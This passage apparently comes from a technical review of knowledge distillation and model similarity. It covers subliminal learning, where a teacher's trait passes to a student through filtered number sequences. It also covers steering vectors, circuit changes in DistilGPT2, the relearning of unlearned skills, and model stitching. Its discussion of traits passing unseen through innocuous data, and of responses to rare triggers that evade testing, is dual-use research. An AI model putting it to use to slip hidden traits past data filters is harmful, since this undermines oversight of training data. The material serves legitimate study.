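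If the teacher took one small gradient step, $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that reduces the teacher's own loss fastest, so a small student step whose dot product with $\Delta_T$ is positive also reduces that loss. The argument holds for any distillation inputs, including number sequences and random noise, but it requires the student and teacher to start with the same weights. If the student starts with different weights, a different table replaces one of the two $J$s, and the product can have either sign. The student's outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training.

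However, the guarantee is weak, because the overlap can be positive but tiny. The student with two weights matched the auxiliary output perfectly but recovered only 2% of the rise in the main one. The theorem also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, whereas the student in the owl experiment trained on sampled text that the researchers had filtered, so nobody could have predicted from the theorem alone that a love of owls would pass through numbers.

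The theorem also doesn't cover long training. After the first step, the student's table $J$ is no longer the one it shared with the teacher, so the theorem doesn't guarantee where later steps lead. A teacher that has trained for a long time may also be too far from its starting weights for the approximation to hold. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student initially gets a clearer signal as the teacher moves further from the start, but beyond some point the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

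### Reading digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small digit classifier, where it is easier to study. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats the experiment with 100 random seeds. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary ones. The teacher trains on MNIST for five epochs using only the ten digit outputs. Its auxiliary outputs still change because they depend on the same hidden layers.

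The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains for five epochs on 60,000 images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's probabilities for the three auxiliary outputs. The researchers then test its ten digit outputs on real digits. On average it classifies 55.3% of the test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, though single runs range from 26% to 76%. This student is trained on neither digit images nor the teacher's digit probabilities, whereas in the experiment by Hinton and colleagues with no images of a 3, the student's soft labels still included a probability for 3.

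Kitkana and Arora tested whether the theorem's mechanism persists beyond the first step by comparing, throughout training, the gradient the student followed with the gradient that would have improved its digit reading. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from every step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%. In another test, they held the auxiliary outputs close to their initial values during the first epoch, then gradually relaxed this constraint. The overlap shrank early in training, but the students still reached 49.0% accuracy.

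The students' loss curves for imitating the teacher's auxiliary outputs looked the same with and without the overlap. Measuring how hard these outputs are to imitate would therefore give both groups of students the same score, even though one group classified more than half of the digits correctly and the other did no better than chance.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain the digit result with a variant of the neural tangent kernel, the measure of how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Their kernel links different outputs as well as different inputs. Let $K$ record how much training the auxiliary outputs on a noise image changes the class logits for a digit. If teacher and student each take one step from the same weights, the student's logits for that digit change by about

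$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, K K^\top \nabla \ell$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the slope of the teacher's loss with respect to its logits, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the two learning rates. The teacher's training on the digit affects its auxiliary outputs through $K^\top$, and the student's training on those outputs affects its logits through $K$. A matrix times its own transpose can shrink a signal or erase parts of it, but it can't reverse it.

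Unlike the theorem, the kernel account also predicts which set-ups work best. Three auxiliary outputs on one noise image can change the ten logits in at most three independent directions, so adding auxiliary outputs should increase transfer. Random noise should work better than structured images because it excites all the directions in the hidden layers instead of a few. Li and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed both predictions and that transfer required shared starting weights. Their exact formula covers one step on one example. With longer training, other examples contribute terms that may be positive or negative, so Kitkana and Arora's measurements over whole training runs are useful.

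### Why shared initial weights made no difference in 2021

Stanton and colleagues had tried the same kind of shared start years earlier and found no benefit. They trained ResNet-20 students on CIFAR-100 to imitate a ResNet-20 teacher, starting some from the teacher's initial weights and others from new random ones. Over ten runs of each, students that shared the teacher's initial weights agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, and the others agreed on 77.2%. The average KL divergence was 0.84 for both groups. Students with the shared start had activations slightly more like the teacher's, but the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

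The experiments differ in how much a student can learn without sharing the teacher's starting weights. Auxiliary outputs on noise mean little outside the network that produced them, so a digit student with different starting weights gets almost no useful information from them. Stanton and colleagues gave their students the teacher's probabilities for all 100 classes on real photographs. Those probabilities are useful to any student, and they were enough to reach 77% agreement from random starting weights.

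The digit students also trained for much less time. They saw 300,000 images in total, while a student sees 15 million over the 300 epochs that Stanton and colleagues used by default. The theorem covers only the first step, so a shared start could have sped up early training without affecting the end. The published comparison gives only the final agreement. If students with the teacher's initial weights reached 60% agreement after less training, imitation was easier by that measure, even though the error left at the end was the same.

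The teachers' weights had probably also moved by different amounts. The digit teacher took about 250 training steps on an easy task, while the ResNet-20 had to learn 100 classes of photographs. Mixing a quarter of the ResNet-20 teacher's final weights into the student's starting weights had not been enough for a good copy, so the teacher's initial weights, which contain none of its training, were unlikely to help more. The owl teacher is the original model with a system prompt, so its weights haven't moved at all, and the student starts from exactly those weights.

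"Shared initialisation" can therefore mean the same random numbers before any training, or the same fully trained base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two. They used small language models, Pythia and OLMo, that come in versions with different initial weights, different training text or the same text in a different order. Teachers with a favourite animal generated numbers as before. The table shows how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student, and those students' median gain over their own controls.

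| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
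| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Starting from the same trained model helped imitation far more than starting from the same random weights. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no clear difference once the models had trained on different text, which fits the 2021 result.

A second experiment by Tang and colleagues supports the point about informative outputs. They trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, including animal names. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. When they removed the animal names from the loss, a Pythia student of a different size from its teacher learned almost nothing, while some transfer between copies remained. No experiment so far has separately varied the available outputs, the length of training and the teacher's distance from its starting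 weights, so their relative importance is still uncertain.

The table also shows that transfer doesn't require a shared base model. Transfer between different models was weak but, according to Tang and colleagues, far more frequent than expected by chance. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models often came after long training that had damaged the student's command of language. Still, the results conflict with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as a random network and says that only a student with the same initial weights can recover the trait from its outputs.

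Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's lists but in random order. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

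### Is the effect an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most experiments with open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each table of original weights $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and $\alpha$ sets the correction's scale.

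In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that LoRA produces the effect. They trained Qwen2.5 students on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. Each preference was weaker at higher and lower ranks. When the researchers trained all the weights freely, the effect disappeared.

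The effect also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, a student of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The usual prompt begins by identifying the model as Qwen. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect, and applying it everywhere except at that word removed most of it.

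Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attributed the rise and fall to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but the lowest ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

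More data removed most of that difference. With 500,000 sequences, students at every rank and fully fine-tuned students all acquired the preference strongly. The extra sequences had to be new. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had a weaker preference than those trained for two passes over 25,800. Penalising large weight changes also helped, and a rank-256 student with this penalty did about as well as a rank-8 student without it.

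Feng and colleagues suggest that a general liking for cats is a simple change to the model that fits the numbers. A student with little freedom, or with too many sequences to memorise, is more likely to learn it. In the digit classifier, where the trait is more complicated, transfer did rise and then fall with rank, peaking between 8 and 64.

Their figures come from the learning rate that gave the strongest trait in each case, so they show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is. But in other experiments too, the effect didn't require a low rank. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on 100,000 sequences multiplied the probability of the teacher's favourite answer by about 48 on average at rank 8 and by about 31 at rank 256. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia.

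The claim that LoRA causes the effect is therefore wrong, but the fine-tuning method strongly affects its size. With the same teacher, starting weights and text, the student's preference was 3% or 87%, depending on how its weights could change. These results don't address the finding about system prompts, which suggests that some students learn a reaction to a familiar prompt rather than a general preference.

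### A direction in the activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that a system prompt about owls acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations. They found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with the owl prompt and with a neutral one, and the student's by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors pointed in similar directions.

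They then intervened on both vectors. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the system prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt produced numbers that transferred the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half the trait, and adding that vector to the original model made it express the trait without training. These interventions are stronger evidence than the similarity of the two vectors, because they show that changing the vector changes the behaviour.

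The account may also explain why some traits fail to transfer. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen, four had steering vectors that never made the model name them, and students didn't learn to prefer those four. For Pythia, Tang and colleagues could no longer detect a link between steering and transfer once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

A vector that makes a model favor owls also changes the numbers it writes, but how they change depends on the model's other weights. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait vector usually helped a model predict numbers written by a copy of itself with the same trait, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Training an OLMo student to imitate a Qwen teacher would therefore not push it toward its own owl vector.

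Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, but later results contradict this. Feng and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent when they trained on 100,000 different sequences, but not when they trained on 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent in Pythia by using a higher learning rate.

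The steering-vector account doesn't extend naturally to the digit classifier. That teacher has no system prompt, and shifting the activations by the same amount for every image is unlikely to turn an untrained network into one that tells ten digits apart. The kernel account explains the digit result better, but its guarantee holds only close to the shared starting weights. In both explanations, the student must respond to training much as the teacher would.

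### Common origin without common behaviour

A training step on the same example changes the outputs of two copies of a base model in similar ways because their weights are nearly the same, even if they answer questions about owls differently. Transfer of a trait through unrelated data can therefore reveal that two models have an undisclosed common origin. For example, traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in this way, which suggests that they share a checkpoint, but confirming this would require OpenAI's own records.

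A failed transfer is much weaker evidence about origin than a successful one. Transfer can fail because the rank is too high, there is too little data or the prompt is different. It can fail even between identical models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, early checkpoints of Pythia passed hardly any preference to copies of themselves. The effect also depends on the direction of transfer, and numbers from one checkpoint about 60% of the way through training had more effect on later checkpoints than on that checkpoint itself. Because different models sometimes transfer traits weakly, a test for common origin has to compare the size of the effect with that between models known to be unrelated.

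A trait can transfer easily without being copied faithfully. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how a teacher's trait changed a student's liking for 30 alternatives, such as colours or cities. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of their evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. The student usually moved towards related answers, but a measure of the teacher's trait alone would miss most of the change.

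A common origin can also distort a similarity measurement based on how much training imitation takes. If a student that starts as $f$ learns to imitate $g$ quickly, the two may already behave alike, or they may behave differently but descend from the same base model, so that training on $g$'s outputs moves $f$ toward $g$. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter can train a second student that starts from an unrelated model of the same design, with outputs as far from $g$'s as $f$'s are. If the second student needs much more training, similar outputs can't explain why $f$ learned so quickly, and a common origin becomes the more likely reason.

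## Same outputs, different internal workings

A student that reproduces its teacher's answers may compute them differently. To find out how a student works, researchers have to examine its components, compare its activations with the teacher's, or train it further and see what it learns quickly.

### Which parts of GPT-2 survive distillation

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12. Each layer in either model has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activations separately. The task was to continue a sequence of numbers embedded in text.

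To find out which components mattered, the researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with their average over altered prompts. They then measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the correct next number over the last number in the prompt. If the preference fell below 80% of its original strength, they counted the component as part of the model's circuit, the set of components that perform the task. The table shows how the preference changed when they removed the most important heads.

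| What the head does | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Finds repeated items | −28% | No such head |
| Finds the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Carries the numbers to the last token | −42% | −73% |
| Attends to the last number to find the next | −35% | −78% |

The student lacks the teacher's attention head for repeated items, and removing any of the other three heads does 1.7 to 2.6 times as much damage to the student as to the teacher. The student also seems to have merged the teacher's MLPs 9 and 10, which compute the next number, into its own MLP 4, which has cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 to them. The student has no counterpart to the teacher's MLP 8, which made the teacher more likely to mistakenly repeat the last number. Haskins and Adams found similar changes between BERT, an older language model, and its student DistilBERT.

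They attribute these changes to the student's smaller size, which forces it to keep only what matters most. The positions of the heads suggest another cause. The teacher finds the numbers with head 4 of layer 4, and the student with head 4 of layer 2. The other two pairs also have matching head numbers, 11 in one pair and 1 in the other. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the chance of three such matches between unrelated networks is 1 in 1,728.

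DistilGPT2 therefore probably started with copies of some of its teacher's layers. The matched heads come from the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9. The missing head and MLP come from layers 1 and 8, which the student may never have received. If so, the student started with the matched heads rather than learning them by imitation, and a student with random initial weights might have ended up with a quite different circuit.

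### A score for matching components

Haskins and Adams also condensed the comparison into one number. They pair each of the teacher's components with the student's most similar one and calculate

$$A = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} S_i\,\big(1 - |I^i_S - I^i_T|\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of pairs and $S_i$ is the similarity of the activations in pair $i$. $I^i_S$ and $I^i_T$ are the influences of the student's and teacher's components, which means the damage from removing each one divided by the largest such damage in the same model. A score of 1 would mean that every pair had identical activations and the same relative influence.

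Dividing by the largest damage hides much of the student's heavier reliance on single heads. Suppose the three matched pairs in the table were the only components and had identical activations. The student's influences would be 1, 0.83 and 0.88, and the teacher's would be 0.80, 1 and 0.84. The score would be 0.86, even though each head matters about twice as much to the student. If every head mattered exactly twice as much to the student, the score would be a perfect 1.

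GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.94 on number sequences, 0.90 on word sequences, and 0.94 on trivia questions, which both models usually got wrong. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.72 on number sequences. But DistilBERT also differs from GPT-2 in reading text in both directions, so the lower score doesn't show how much of the 0.94 is due to distillation. A six-layer GPT-2 trained without a teacher would be a better control. It would also show whether DistilGPT2's heavier reliance on single heads comes from distillation or from having fewer layers.

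### When close outputs mean close activations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied the question mathematically for the last layer of activations. Their theory covers any model that computes its probabilities as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of $M$ activations that the model computes for an input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a list of $M$ weights for the answer $y$. Their dot product is the logit for $y$. Most classifiers and language models have this form.

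If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their activations are the same up to an invertible linear map. For example, one model's activations might be a rotated version of the other's, with its weights rotated to match. This result requires the activations and weights to vary in all $M$ directions, which is possible only if there are more answers than directions. GPT-2 easily has enough answers, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer activations.

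Almost identical probabilities guarantee much less. In the earlier BMW example, a student that swapped the teacher's logits for garbage truck and carrot had a KL divergence of about 0.01 from the teacher. Doubling the weights $g(y)$ in both models doubles all their logits, which makes both models more confident and reduces the divergence about 200-fold, to 0.00005. This doesn't change either model's activations, so they remain as different as before.

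Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction. In a two-dimensional example, a model's activations form one cluster for each class of pictures, and the clusters are arranged around a circle. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. Both classify every picture correctly, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When the researchers increased the length of every $g(y)$ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of how well a linear map could relate the activations stayed at about 0.001 out of 1.

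Ordinary training can also rearrange clusters. The researchers trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10 with only two activations in the last layer. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. But the KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical.

Nielsen and colleagues get a guarantee by comparing log-probabilities instead of probabilities. For each answer, they rescale both models' log-probabilities by how much they vary between inputs, subtract one from the other, and calculate the standard deviation of the difference. They do the same for each input, across answers. Their distance is essentially the largest of these standard deviations. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the two models' activations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 means a linear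 map can make the activations match. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to 0.

The guarantee is useful only when $2M\varepsilon$ is below 1. This requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.25 for two activations and below 0.0005 for 1,000. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. In practice, activations may be more similar than this worst case implies, since wider networks in another experiment were closer by this distance and had more similar activations. The theory also doesn't cover earlier layers, so two models could satisfy the guarantee and still compute the same final activations in different ways.

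The experimenter's access to the teacher therefore affects how much a good copy reveals about the last layer. A student trained to match logits has to reproduce even the teacher's scores for very unlikely answers. An experimenter who sees only sampled text would need about a million samples to see a one-in-a-million answer once.

### Relearning a suppressed skill

Training two models further can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in their outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on texts in both languages, so that it would behave as if it had never seen Korean. They trained a third model, with random initial weights,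 in the same way. The KL divergence from the English-only model approached zero for both imitators.

Next, the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean text in the bilingual model's original training. They tried ten learning rates and used the best result at each point. The formerly bilingual student learned Korean much faster than its teacher, while the student that started from random weights learned about as fast as the teacher. The same happened when the skill was multiplication and division instead of Korean.

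The formerly bilingual student resembles the masked digit classifier in the earlier thought experiment, which answered "7" to everything but still had all the layers needed to read digits. In both cases, the output layer no longer shows a skill that the earlier layers make easy to restore. Relearning speed also measures how much training a model needs to imitate something, in this case a third source, Korean text. Two models can therefore need no further training to imitate each other but very different amounts to imitate something else.

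In practice, nobody has a perfect English-only model to copy, so developers suppress a skill directly, which is called unlearning. One method that Lee and colleagues tested trains a model to give every answer the same probability on problems it should no longer solve. It reduced a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The model quickly relearned the suppressed skill. A student that started with random weights and was distilled from this model behaved much like it but took far longer to learn multiplication and division, in some cases almost as long as a model that had never learned them.

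The result depended on how little of the skill remained in the teacher's outputs. Another unlearning method, which disrupts the model's activations, left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and the student trained to imitate it relearned them more easily. That student may have picked up part of the skill from the teacher's outputs.

Lee and colleagues also tried starting students from a mixture of the suppressed model's weights and random noise, similar to the mixtures Stanton and colleagues used. Removing more of the old weights made the student slower to relearn the skill, but also increased the training it needed to match the teacher. At the strongest settings, the students were as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and the whole process took 60–80% as much computation as training that model.

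If a student needs little training to match its teacher because it started near the teacher's weights, it may also keep more of the skills that the teacher has but doesn't show. Someone who saw only the outputs and the amount of training would call this student the better copy. Whether that is right depends on whether a good copy should keep those hidden skills.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Two models can also differ on inputs too rare to appear in the distillation or test data. If a teacher and student agree on all of 10,000 random test inputs, the experimenter can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.03% of inputs from the same source. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, that could still mean 3,000 disagreements a day. If these all involve one unusual kind of request, the student could fail completely to copy the teacher on that kind even though their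 average agreement is high.

Even this limit doesn't apply to inputs from another source. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Some learned to use only the digit's shape and others only the colour. On images where each digit had its own colour, both kinds were over 98% accurate, so they agreed on at least 96% of images. If digits and colours were paired at random, a shape classifier and a colour classifier would agree on about 10% of images.

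On such inputs, a student may lack a response that the teacher gives only to a rare trigger, or it may have an odd response of its own that the distillation data never corrected. Neither difference would change the measured fidelity.

### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi, who used it in 2015 to study whether image classifiers learn equivalent representations. If $f_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ layers of a network $f$, and $g_{>j}$ is everything after layer $j$ of a network $g$, the stitched network is

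$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

The experimenter trains only $T$, the stitching layer. It is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. In an image classifier, $T$ applies the same map at every position in the picture. The stitch succeeds if $h$ is nearly as accurate as $g$.

The experimenter can train $T$ on the true labels or on $g$'s outputs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) explains that using $g$'s outputs makes the stitched network imitate $g$. In that case, stitching is distillation with a student whose weights are almost all frozen. Both versions are called task-loss matching because the loss depends only on the stitched network's final outputs.

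In early experiments, researchers stitched together networks trained separately on the same task with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that the networks had learned much the same thing. But in 2022, Hernandez and colleagues reported in *Model Stitching* that some small classifiers stayed accurate even when the stitch joined layers far apart, which do quite different jobs.

### Success with abnormal activations

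Balogh and Jelasity used a very easy test to check whether stitching can identify matching layers. A layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each method picked the right layer.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
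|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA, without stitching | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

With task-loss matching, a layer often looked more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitching layer was producing activations that $g$ never normally receives but still classifies correctly. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from those caused by unfamiliar pictures. The detectors could usually separate stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even though the stitched networks were usually accurate. This sometimes happened even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and training began with a map that changed nothing.

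The remedy they recommend is direct matching, which ignores the final answers and makes the stitched activations as close as possible to $g$'s own:

$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert$$

They solved for $T$ by linear algebra with just 100 pictures, so the result doesn't depend on an optimiser. Whenever direct matching gave an accurate network, the detector also classified the activations as normal. In the table, direct matching still does poorly on pairs of transformers, as does every other measure tested.

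### Stitching noise into a classifier

Smith and colleagues make a more basic objection, which Smith and Marcu (2024) first raised in a workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*. They argue that a stitch can succeed even when the two networks use entirely different information. They stitched a network trained only on plain patches of colour into one trained to classify grey digits. With a stitching layer trained to connect each colour to a digit, the combined network classified colour patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits. By the usual standard, this result makes the two networks compatible.

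They then replaced the first network with random clusters of numbers, one per class, and fed these through a stitching layer into a network trained on ImageNet. When the stitching layer was placed just before the network's third block of layers, or anywhere later, the combined network classified at least 96% of the noise correctly, better than the original network's 76% on real photographs. In an experiment much like the example of the classifier with renamed labels, they stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one place. This also worked, especially in later layers.

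This is probably because the classes were already in separate clusters. An affine map can send ten points to any ten chosen places if the points span nine dimensions. So the stitching layer only has to send each cluster somewhere that $g$ assigns to the desired class, whatever the cluster originally represented. When Smith and colleagues blurred the clusters with more noise, accuracy fell.

The two groups disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching a suitable way to show that two networks are not similar, because it is so permissive that failure is informative. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a good map. For the same reason, a student network's poor imitation doesn't prove that two networks differ. The problem is smaller for stitching, which trains only one affine layer, but the layers of $g$ after it still make the search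 nonlinear.

Stitching also needs a baseline. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using an untrained network as $f$. Any accuracy the stitched network then reaches comes from what the stitching layer learns from random features, and the experimenter can compare it with the accuracy reached with a trained $f$.

### Checking what both networks ignore

Direct matching doesn't fully answer Smith and colleagues' objection. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with added coloured pixels, using a different colour for each class. The network relied on the pixels so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary pictures. Yet in the deep layers, it scored as highly similar to a normal classifier under every form of stitching, including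 direct matching. They also think direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises differences in activations that $g$'s later layers ignore.

Their solution tests whether the two networks ignore the same things. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it until $f$'s activations at layer $i$ are almost the same as for a real photograph, though $g$ may respond to the two images quite differently. They train the stitching layer on these artificial images, with $g$'s responses as the target, and then test it on real photographs. If $g$ responds differently to an artificial image than to the original photograph, the stitching layer learns the wrong map and the stitched network does badly.

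With this method, the similarity between the pixel network and the normal classifier soon fell to chance level. A second normal classifier with different initial weights remained much more similar to the first. The method also distinguished networks trained to resist adversarial examples from ordinary ones, although earlier stitching experiments had found the two kinds alike. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true similarity score to check their results against, and they tested only image classifiers.

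### What stitching and imitation each detect

In ordinary distillation, the student can change all its weights, so it can learn features it lacked at the start. A stitched network can use only what the frozen early layers pass on. If those layers have discarded a digit's shape, no stitching layer can recover it. How hard it is for a network to imitate another therefore depends on what it can learn, while stitching loss depends more on what its activations already contain.

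The masked classifier and the untrained network both always answer "7", so neither needs any training to imitate the other. But if the masked classifier's early layers were stitched to the last layer of the original digit classifier, the combined network would read digits perfectly with a stitching layer that changes nothing. The untrained network's layers would need a trained stitching layer and would probably do worse. Stitching can also show where two models differ. If the early layers of a model with suppressed Korean still worked when joined to the late layers of the original bilingual model, the suppression would have to be mostly in the late layers.

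Imitation works on closed commercial models, whereas stitching needs the weights of both networks. Imitation also tests the whole function, including how the last layer turns activations into answers. Two networks that differ only in their last layer can be stitched together without loss just before that layer, even if they never give the same answer.
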